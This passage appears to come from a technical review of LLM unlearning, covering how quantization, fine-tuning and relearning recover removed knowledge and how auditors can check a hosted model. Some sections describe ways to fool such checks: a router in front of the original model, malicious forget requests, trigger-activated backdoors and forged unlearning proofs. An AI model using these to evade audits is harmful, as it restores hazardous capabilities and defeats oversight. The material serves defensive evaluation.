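A user can have a program search for wording that brings out the supposedly forgotten answer. If the search succeeds, the model still had the knowledge, but a failed search doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because another search might have worked. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites an earlier study in which RMU, an unlearning method, withstood many automated attacks but people broke it with prompts they wrote by hand.

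Inspecting a model's activations can't confirm that knowledge is gone either. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read an answer from them. Deeb and Roger note that probes score poorly on RMU models even though prompts can still extract the knowledge. Knowledge can remain in the weights without appearing in the activations that a probe examines.

Defences against prompt attacks can help. O'Brien and colleagues combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its activations are disturbed. The combination tended to resist some prompt attacks better than circuit breaking alone, though the two performed about equally overall. But resistance to prompts is little evidence of resistance to retraining. In *UnlearningSoup* (2026), relearning was a substantially stronger attack than any of the prompts.

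### Compression

Many hosts quantize models, and this alone can undo unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested models trained to forget news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with a retain term kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% when quantized to 4 bits. At 8 bits, they behaved much as they did at full precision.

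One score measures how closely a model's continuations of passages from the novels match the original wording. The original model scored 99.8, and gradient ascent with a KL retain term reduced this to 13.0. Quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6. A model retrained without the novels scored about 14 before and after quantization, so quantization did not create the knowledge.

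The cause is rounding. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200. The 4-bit values are then 25 apart, and the 8-bit values about 1.6 apart. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 4, both round to 0 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 3.1 and 4.7. A tiny change can survive if it moves a weight across a rounding boundary, so Zhang and colleagues are too strict when they write that a change must exceed a whole step. But if the weights are spread evenly, a change of 1 gives only 4% of them a different 4-bit value, compared with 64% at 8 bits.

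Unlearning methods make small updates because large ones damage the model. Zhang and colleagues tried larger updates, restricted to the parts of the network that respond most to the forget set. For NPO with a retain term, the larger updates cut the 4-bit model's score for reciting the novels from 66.0 to zero. For one version of gradient ascent, they also cut the score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

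Quantization restores less knowledge after newer unlearning methods. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), conversion to 4 bits raised the score for reciting news articles by 4.7 points, to 5.8, but didn't raise the score for books. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of WMDP knowledge at either 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. Testing the effect of quantization takes little compute, and an operator should run every check on the exact file it plans to serve.

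### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

A customer who fine-tunes an unlearned model for ordinary work can restore forgotten knowledge without meaning to. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method for making a model forget everything outside a chosen field. After the unlearned model was fine-tuned on 400 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, attacks on it succeeded about 40% of the time. The paper recommends the method only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards.

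Yoon and colleagues found that recovery depends less on how close the new text is to the forgotten subject than was usually thought. The earlier view was based on experiments from a benchmark called BLUR. Those experiments used one training pass over each dataset, so larger datasets got more updates. Yoon and colleagues re-ran them with the same number of updates for every dataset and recorded the highest recovery during training. Most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as descriptions of the characters.

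Yoon and colleagues argue that shared sentence structure matters more. They score the similarity of two texts as

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other, and |s| is a text's length. "Born in Rome" and "Born in Oslo" are 12 characters long and four edits apart, so their similarity is about 0.67.

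In the main experiment, a model unlearned ten authors in the TOFU dataset and was tested on their full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the first set restored none of the missing names, even though its questions contained them. Retraining on the second set restored the names within a few updates.

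The models had apparently learned to stop answering a particular form of question, and further training on that form reversed this. TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, which probably makes the reversal easier than it would be with a varied collection of research papers. Yoon and colleagues found that paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning suppressed the recovery and made forgetting faster.

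### The split relearning test

Retraining on the forgotten material itself is a stronger attack, but the result is hard to interpret. If the model answers correctly afterwards, it may have remembered the facts or simply learned them again. Deeb and Roger designed a test that separates the two:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
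2. Divide them at random into two groups, T and V. Deeb and Roger used 628 questions for T and 157 for V.
3. Unlearn all the facts in both groups.
4. Retrain the unlearned model on T only.
5. Test it on V.

The retraining never mentions the facts in V, so if the model can now answer questions about them, those facts must have remained in its weights after unlearning. In that case, unlearning had suppressed the facts in T and V in the same way, and retraining on T reversed this for both.

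This reasoning fails if T reveals answers to questions in V. If T included the date of a treaty and V asked in which decade the countries signed it, retraining on T would teach the model the answer. Deeb and Roger therefore removed overlapping questions from WMDP and made a set of random birthdays for invented people. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

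Their definition of removal is strict. Let θ be the original weights, U the unlearning procedure and Y the answer to a question. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If history had gone the other way, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

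In practice, they measured a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

In 2024, the recovery rate was at least 88% for facts learned in pretraining. This held for RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent with a retain term, at settings that kept general ability largely intact. Much stronger unlearning also often failed to prevent recovery.

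The rate doesn't fall to zero when no knowledge is recovered, because guessing still gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scores 70%, a model that guesses every answer has a rate of about 36%. For the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, two of the three methods had rates below 35%. That could mean almost no recovery, so benchmarks built on invented facts can make a method look more effective than it is. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found the same bias in models that handle images, which forgot fine-tuned faces and landmarks much faster than real ones.

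Passing the test doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on the facts in T might not recover those in V. The test also can't cover skills such as programming, because training a model on part of a skill teaches it the rest.

### Newer methods on the same test

Xiao and colleagues used the split test to evaluate MCU, which directs unlearning away from a model's dominant components. They combined MCU with CIR, the related filter on gradients, and with a forget loss called MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of some layers at right angles to their original directions. The table gives accuracy on V before and after retraining Llama 3.1 8B on T.

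| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% → 43.3% | 32.2% → 39.5% | 31.7% → 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

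Unlearning has improved greatly since 2024. With 25 points subtracted from each score to account for guessing, the retrained RMU model had 91% of the original model's cybersecurity knowledge. The best combination had 20% of the original's cybersecurity knowledge and 4% of its biology knowledge, and its MMLU scores stayed within 1.3 points of the original's 65.1%.

CIR accounts for most of the gain. Adding MCU to plain RMU lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining by less than a point. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after retraining, which fell from 17.0 to 5.7 points when they added MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR. About half of that reduction comes from a higher score before retraining, so the score after retraining is the better measure. They leave prompt attacks and quantization to future work, so an operator would have to test those separately.

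### When a relearning attack fails

A model can seem to resist relearning because the attack was too weak. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tried many training settings and included a model that had never seen the forgotten data. Some settings recovered nothing from any model and others damaged every model, and neither result shows whether a model resists relearning. Access to the forgotten examples made the greatest difference, and indirect substitutes recovered far less. A tester should therefore first confirm that the attack works against an unlearning method known to be weak, and compare the result with a model that never had the knowledge.

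A model can also appear to resist relearning because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had gone through unlearning on WMDP. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points under a modest attack. Some other versions regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the unlearning method NPO cut Zephyr 7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 26%. Retraining on 60 samples from the forget set brought it back to 63%, roughly what Zephyr scores without unlearning. Sixty samples are unlikely to teach that much biology, so most of the knowledge had probably survived. With the paper's immunization method, which tries to make a model harder to retrain, accuracy reached only 36%.

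### Scoring the whole retraining path

Most tests check a model before and after an attack, but how long it holds out also matters. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, retrain a model for 500 steps and evaluate it every 100. Safety at step t is the share of WMDP biology questions it gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general benchmarks. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) adds up their product along the way:

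$$\mathrm{TRI}=\int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\cdot\mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

The published scores are all below 1, so they must be averages over the path, with the integral divided by T.

Suppose two models start with a safety score of 0.7 and end at 0.4, while their capability stays at 0.6. The product of the two scores falls from 0.42 to 0.24. If one model's safety drops after 400 of the 500 steps and the other's after 100, their TRIs are 0.384 and 0.276. A test of only the endpoints would rate them equal. Multiplying the scores at each step also prevents a model from getting credit for being safe at one time and capable at another.

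Among 11 models, Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini came first with a score of 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. A Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. This difference of 0.005 is too small to mean anything, because each evaluation used only 100 questions per benchmark and changing the attack's batch size moved Llama 3.1's score by 0.022.

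TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated attacks, ranked last. Its TRI is 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning the model answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must have been failing to answer properly, as its average capability of 0.144 confirms.

The TRI exposes such failures well but is a poor measure of resistance by itself. It doesn't subtract the starting score, so a model that never knew much biology gets a good TRI even if retraining affects it quickly. The safety and capability curves are more informative than the single number.

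### Raising the cost of recovery

Defenders reply that a safeguard can be useful without being permanent. Many people who would misuse a model lack the skill, data or patience to retrain it, and each extra obstacle stops some of them. The best support for this comes from filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, rarely survived more than a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Their filtered models showed substantial resistance to up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on weapons-related biology text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards they tested for comparison could withstand.

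Filtering's advantage over unlearning varies between experiments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured how much retraining brings a model back to the level of an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens to retrain a model whose training data had whole documents removed as to retrain one treated with RMU, and 13 times as many when only the hazardous tokens had been removed. The gap between filtering and RMU grew with model size, but larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining, whichever method was used.

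Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) mixed gradient ascent on the unwanted subject into pretraining on filtered data. In a 1-billion-parameter model with medicine as the unwanted subject, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens to restore the suppressed knowledge as with filtering alone. They measured how well the model predicted medical papers, not whether it could help with a dangerous task. Stronger suppression also reduced performance on other text somewhat, though the trade-off improved as models grew.

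The attack is still cheap in absolute terms. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in around nine hours. The experiment shows that filtering resists a much longer attack than unlearning does, but a serious group could afford an attack many times longer than the one tested. Finding suitable text and the expertise to use it would probably be harder than paying for the computing time.

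Filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so someone who already has the text may not need to retrain the model. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look up, and less well if a search tool can find the documents for them.

### How access changes the verdict

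Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge, whereas privacy law may require real removal. For a model behind a closed endpoint, suppressing harmful knowledge is reasonable as long as the weights stay private and the unlearned model also passes tests with follow-up questions, long conversations and optimised prompts. RMU can be a useful extra layer of protection if its damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects is acceptable. Relearning tests are still worth running, because a new prompt may draw out knowledge that remains in the weights.

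When an endpoint offers fine-tuning, the customer chooses some of the training data, so resistance to prompts is not enough. Screening that data for hazardous topics would miss harmless examples whose form restores the unlearned knowledge, as the name questions did in TOFU. The provider should test each customer's fine-tuned copy before serving it and keep the usual filters on its answers. The provider can also limit the number of training steps, which makes methods such as MCU and CIR more useful than they would be against unlimited retraining.

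Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall the copies or limit what people do with them. The unlearning methods tested here at best delay recovery of the knowledge, and the split-test results for the best ones come from short attacks. Filtering the training data before or during pretraining has the strongest evidence, but it has to be done before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends combining filtering with other safeguards, partly because researchers don't yet know which training texts produce which abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning, and realistic tests of it, as unsolved problems. If recovery of the knowledge would be catastrophic, a developer can't rely on unlearning to make the weights safe to publish.

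## Using fingerprinting and unlearning on the same model

An operator that removes hazardous knowledge from a model and then pays another company to host it needs both defences. Unlearning has to come first, because it changes the weights and makes any earlier reference record out of date. The order of work is:

1. Unlearn the material, and keep the original file and the forget set in private storage.
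2. Convert the result to the precision the host will serve, since quantization can bring knowledge back, and evaluate that exact file.
3. Freeze the file, sign its hash, and withdraw approval from the original.
4. Choose test prompts using the unlearned model and record its answers at the host's settings.
5. Monitor the endpoint against the new record.

The third step is easy to overlook. The developer's signature on the original file stays valid after unlearning, so a host that checks only for a valid signature would load either version. The operator should therefore specify the one hash it now approves.

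Monitoring against a fingerprint taken before unlearning would raise alarms about a change the operator made on purpose, and those alarms could hide a later, unauthorised change. B3IT, for example, would keep reporting a change on any border input where unlearning had broken the tie.

The old record is still useful as a second point of comparison, if both records contain the same prompts:

| Old record | New record | Likely explanation |
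|---|---|---|
| Differs | Matches | The endpoint serves the unlearned model |
| Matches | Differs | The endpoint serves the original |
| Matches | Matches | These prompts can't separate the two models |
| Differs | Differs | Another model, or a change in how the provider serves it |

### A provider that serves the original

Unlearning can make a model less useful, so a provider has a motive to skip it. *SMS* (2025) points out that a server can avoid this loss of usefulness by only pretending to unlearn. In the hosting case, the provider would accept the unlearned file and keep serving the original.

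An ownership fingerprint would probably match both the original model and the unlearned one, since one derives from the other. General benchmarks do little to distinguish them, because RMU can leave the scores almost unchanged. Questions about the removed subject work much better. Zephyr 7B scored 63.7% on WMDP's biology questions before RMU and 31.2% afterwards. At those rates, an auditor who used 50 of the questions and a cut-off of 24 correct answers would mistake either version for the other only about 1% of the time.

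But a provider can recognise these questions by their subject without knowing who sent them. *CBD* (2026) describes an unlearning method that does this openly, for people who have only API access to a model. Two auxiliary models respond alike to ordinary prompts but differently to prompts about the forgotten material. The system scores each prompt by this difference and routes high-scoring prompts away from the main model, whose weights never change. A dishonest provider could put a similar router in front of the original model and pass the 50-question test. Users could still reach the knowledge with any prompt that the router failed to flag.

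Ren and colleagues also describe methods that unlearn only by adding examples or instructions to the prompt. An operator that relies on such a method has to approve the prompt and the routing software as well as the weights, because the hash of the weights is the same with or without them.

Attestation can expose the swap, however small the edit, if it covers the weights and the customer checks the exact hash. Recomputing customers' answers is less certain to expose it, because a verifier may need a very large number of tokens to tell the two models apart if they give nearly the same probabilities on ordinary requests.

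### Whether unrelated prompts can reveal the swap

No published experiment appears to have run logprob tracking, B3IT, ESF, RESF or Model Equality Testing on a language model before and after unlearning. Chauvin and colleagues did not include unlearning in TinyChange, and it is not one of the six kinds of alteration in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*. How well these tests would work on an unlearned model can therefore only be inferred.

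Logprob tracking can use an arbitrary prompt because ordinary fine-tuning tends to shift answers on every subject. A retain term limits this shift by keeping predictions on retained text close to the original model's. If the KL divergence between the two models is 0.5 on a hazardous prompt, about nine answers are typically enough to make one model 100 times as likely as the other. If the retain term has reduced the divergence to 0.0001 on ordinary prompts, the auditor needs about 46,000 answers.

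RMU should have a similar effect, since it edits only three layers and also protects the model's behaviour on retained text. Even a large edit of this kind may barely change the logits for an unrelated prompt such as the letter "x".

Border inputs may do better than other unrelated prompts. The retain set consists of natural text, so training does little to keep the answers to short random strings unchanged, and a very small shift can break a tie between tokens. An operator with both model files can also search in advance for ordinary prompts to which the two models give different first tokens. The provider could find these disagreements by running both models on every request. But if it then returned the unlearned model's answer to everyone, it would lose much of the benefit of the swap.

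Rounding the weights to 4 bits for serving can erase small unlearning updates, which could make the two files nearly identical. The swap would then be hard to detect, but it would also matter less because the approved model would have regained much of the unlearned knowledge.

The closest experiment with two-sample tests used a small image classifier. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) compares classifiers made to forget ten random images with classifiers retrained without those images. When the tests allowed no difference, three of the four flagged every unlearning method every time. They also flagged classifiers correctly retrained with a different batch size or half as many steps, so a flag doesn't mean that unlearning failed.

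The same paper therefore uses a test with three models: the original M, the unlearned M_u and the retrained M_r. It starts from the hypothesis that

$$\mathrm{MMD}(M_u,M_r)\le\mathrm{MMD}(M_u,M)$$

The test checks whether the unlearned model is at least as close to the retrained model as to the original. It never rejected a correctly retrained classifier, and it always rejected three of the four approximate unlearning methods. An auditor who suspects a swap could adapt it to check whether the endpoint's answers are closer to the unlearned model's or the original's. This should tolerate harmless serving differences better than checking whether the answers match one record exactly.

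### Traces that unlearning leaves

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to tell an original model's outputs from an unlearned one's. They report over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, which gives some support for using such prompts.

That figure doesn't hold for every model when the classifier uses only text. Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* lists the following accuracies for RMU on general exam questions, where guessing would score 50%: 53.7% for Zephyr 7B, 76.9% for Qwen2.5 14B, 78.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 95.8% for Yi 34B. Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the paper, reports 99–100% for NPO on Zephyr. For RMU, accuracy was generally above 90% when the classifier used the activations just before the logits, which an ordinary customer can't see.

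An auditor can also take a majority vote over many answers. If these accuracies apply to single answers, and errors are independent and equally common for both models, a vote over seven answers from Llama would be right about 96% of the time. For Zephyr, reaching 95% would take about 500 answers, assuming its 53.7% accuracy isn't just chance.

The operator should train the classifier on both general prompts and prompts about the forgotten subject. According to Papernotes, a Llama classifier trained only on prompts about that subject scored 52% on general questions. The operator should test the classifier on honest endpoints with different settings, because a new system prompt could also change the style of the answers.

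Someone with the weights may be able to work out what the developer removed. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, introduced a test called FUMA (forensic unlearning membership attacks), with 258 unlearned versions of Llama 2 7B. In the main test, an attacker had to pick the forgotten question from five candidates:

| What the attacker used | Forgotten question ranked first |
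|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% |
| GPT-4's reading of the answers | 22.5% |
| The model's loss, best version | 22.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% |
| Gradient in LoRA layers relative to the others | 99.0% |

In these results, the four wrong candidates could come from any topic. The 99% attack did equally well when all five candidates were about the same topic. In a further test on 30 models, it also found the right question among 2,878 possibilities for 90% of the models.

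The set-up favours the attacker, however. The researchers unlearned single questions for 600 passes using LoRA, and the best attack depends on knowing which layers LoRA changed. A developer who updates all the weights, or hides where the changes are, may leave a weaker trace.

A trace of unlearning gives an auditor evidence that a model has been changed, and it could help expose a provider that still serves the original model. It doesn't establish that the right material is gone, because a provider could create a similar trace by unlearning something harmless. An adversary can also use a trace to identify a model worth attacking and perhaps the subject on which to retrain it.

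Leaving both the original and unlearned models accessible creates a further risk. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts the removed data using logits from both, even if the developer removed the data by retraining from scratch. The operator needs the original for comparisons, but should close its endpoint and keep the file private.

### Tampering through forget requests

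A provider that accepts forget requests from the public lets strangers influence changes to the model's weights. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (2023) gives an early account of how users can make a model lose more than it should by adding extra information to the samples they want removed.

Ren et al. (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, demonstrate a version of this attack on language models. The malicious request contains an unusual number of common, harmless words, and the model learns to associate them with forgetting. Other users then get worse answers when their prompts include those words. Promptfoo's *Stealthy Unlearning Degradation* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 as affected. Ren et al. propose a defence, Scope-aware Unlearning, which adds a term to the training objective that confines forgetting to its intended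 subject. They report that it makes models significantly more robust to the attack.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that users supply only a name and the provider works out what to remove. This prevents an attacker from choosing the wording of the forget set, but an attacker can still do damage with a name alone. In the Proxy Unlearning Attack, which Li and colleagues describe in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, the attacker asks the provider to remove permitted entities whose internal representations overlap with the real target's. An attacker without access to the model's weights can estimate the overlap on another model from the same family.

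In experiments on three subject areas and two model families, the attack damaged the targets but left unrelated knowledge largely intact. The proposed defence, SAUP (superposition-aware unlearning protection), predicts which protected entities a request will affect and repairs the model's knowledge of them after unlearning. It restored most of the lost knowledge while keeping the requested entities suppressed.

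Unlearning can also introduce or activate a backdoor. Li and colleagues review attacks in which someone plants a backdoor in the training data and a later forget request activates it. In one version, other training examples suppress the backdoor until a legitimate request removes their influence. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes an attack by the party that does the unlearning. A malicious supplier releases an open-weight model that seems to have forgotten the material and passes the usual checks, but recovers the knowledge when a prompt contains a trigger.

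If any of this happens before the operator makes the new reference record, monitoring will use the damaged model as its baseline. The operator should therefore use the old record during evaluation. A large shift in answers to unrelated prompts suggests damage beyond the intended subject, although a well-hidden trigger would cause no such shift. Doing the unlearning in-house, or at least keeping a signed log of every request, would make the cause of any damage easier to trace.

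### Proofs of unlearning

A provider could use cryptographic proofs to show that it carried out unlearning, without revealing the weights. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) combines a proof that the provider updated the model correctly with a proof that the deleted item is no longer in the training set. This approach suits exact unlearning, in which the provider retrains without the deleted data, but proving that a whole training run was carried out correctly is impractical for large models.

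A dishonest provider may also be able to forge such a proof. Training usually draws small batches of examples at random, so the provider can choose retained examples that have almost the same effect on the weights as the deleted ones. If a deleted example would raise a weight by 0.30 and two retained examples together would also raise it by 0.30, the update is the same. The proof is then valid even though the model still contains the information. *zkUnlearner* (2025) aims to make proofs of exact unlearning resistant to this kind of forgery.

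*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by proving a fixed edit that involves no random training. The method is for models that people have personalised on their own devices. The device sets to zero the weights on a list published by the developer, adjusts other weights by a set formula to limit the damage, and then proves that it did both. For an image model, generating the proof took about two hours and less than 0.7 GB of memory, and the proof was about 400 MB. The edit preserved about 99% of the image model's personalised accuracy, but on OPT-125M, a very small language model, it recovered only about 70% of the original accuracy.

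*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer prove a model's performance instead of the steps that produced it. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some texts, so the developer can't adjust the weights to suit them. The developer then proves the model's loss on those texts. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations covered took 131 seconds, and verification took less than half a second. The system is not specifically for unlearning, but an auditor could choose passages on the forgotten subject and require a high loss. Putting a router in front of the model wouldn't help the developer pass, because the proof concerns the committed weights.

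The provider could still prove that one file meets the requirement but serve another. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) treats proof of unlearning as one step in a chain of proofs covering the whole pipeline. In the hosting case, the proof of unlearning and the proof of each answer would have to refer to the same commitment.

Even then, the knowledge might remain. Relearning tests have recovered knowledge from RMU models, so a valid proof that the provider applied RMU does not show that the knowledge is gone. A high loss on a text does not show this either, because a model can predict the text badly while its weights retain what it learned from similar ones. A proof of exact retraining is stronger, but it covers only the deleted data, and the model may be able to reconstruct the same knowledge from other texts. The auditor therefore also needs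 relearning tests on the committed file, which require either access to the weights or a provider willing to run the tests under supervision.
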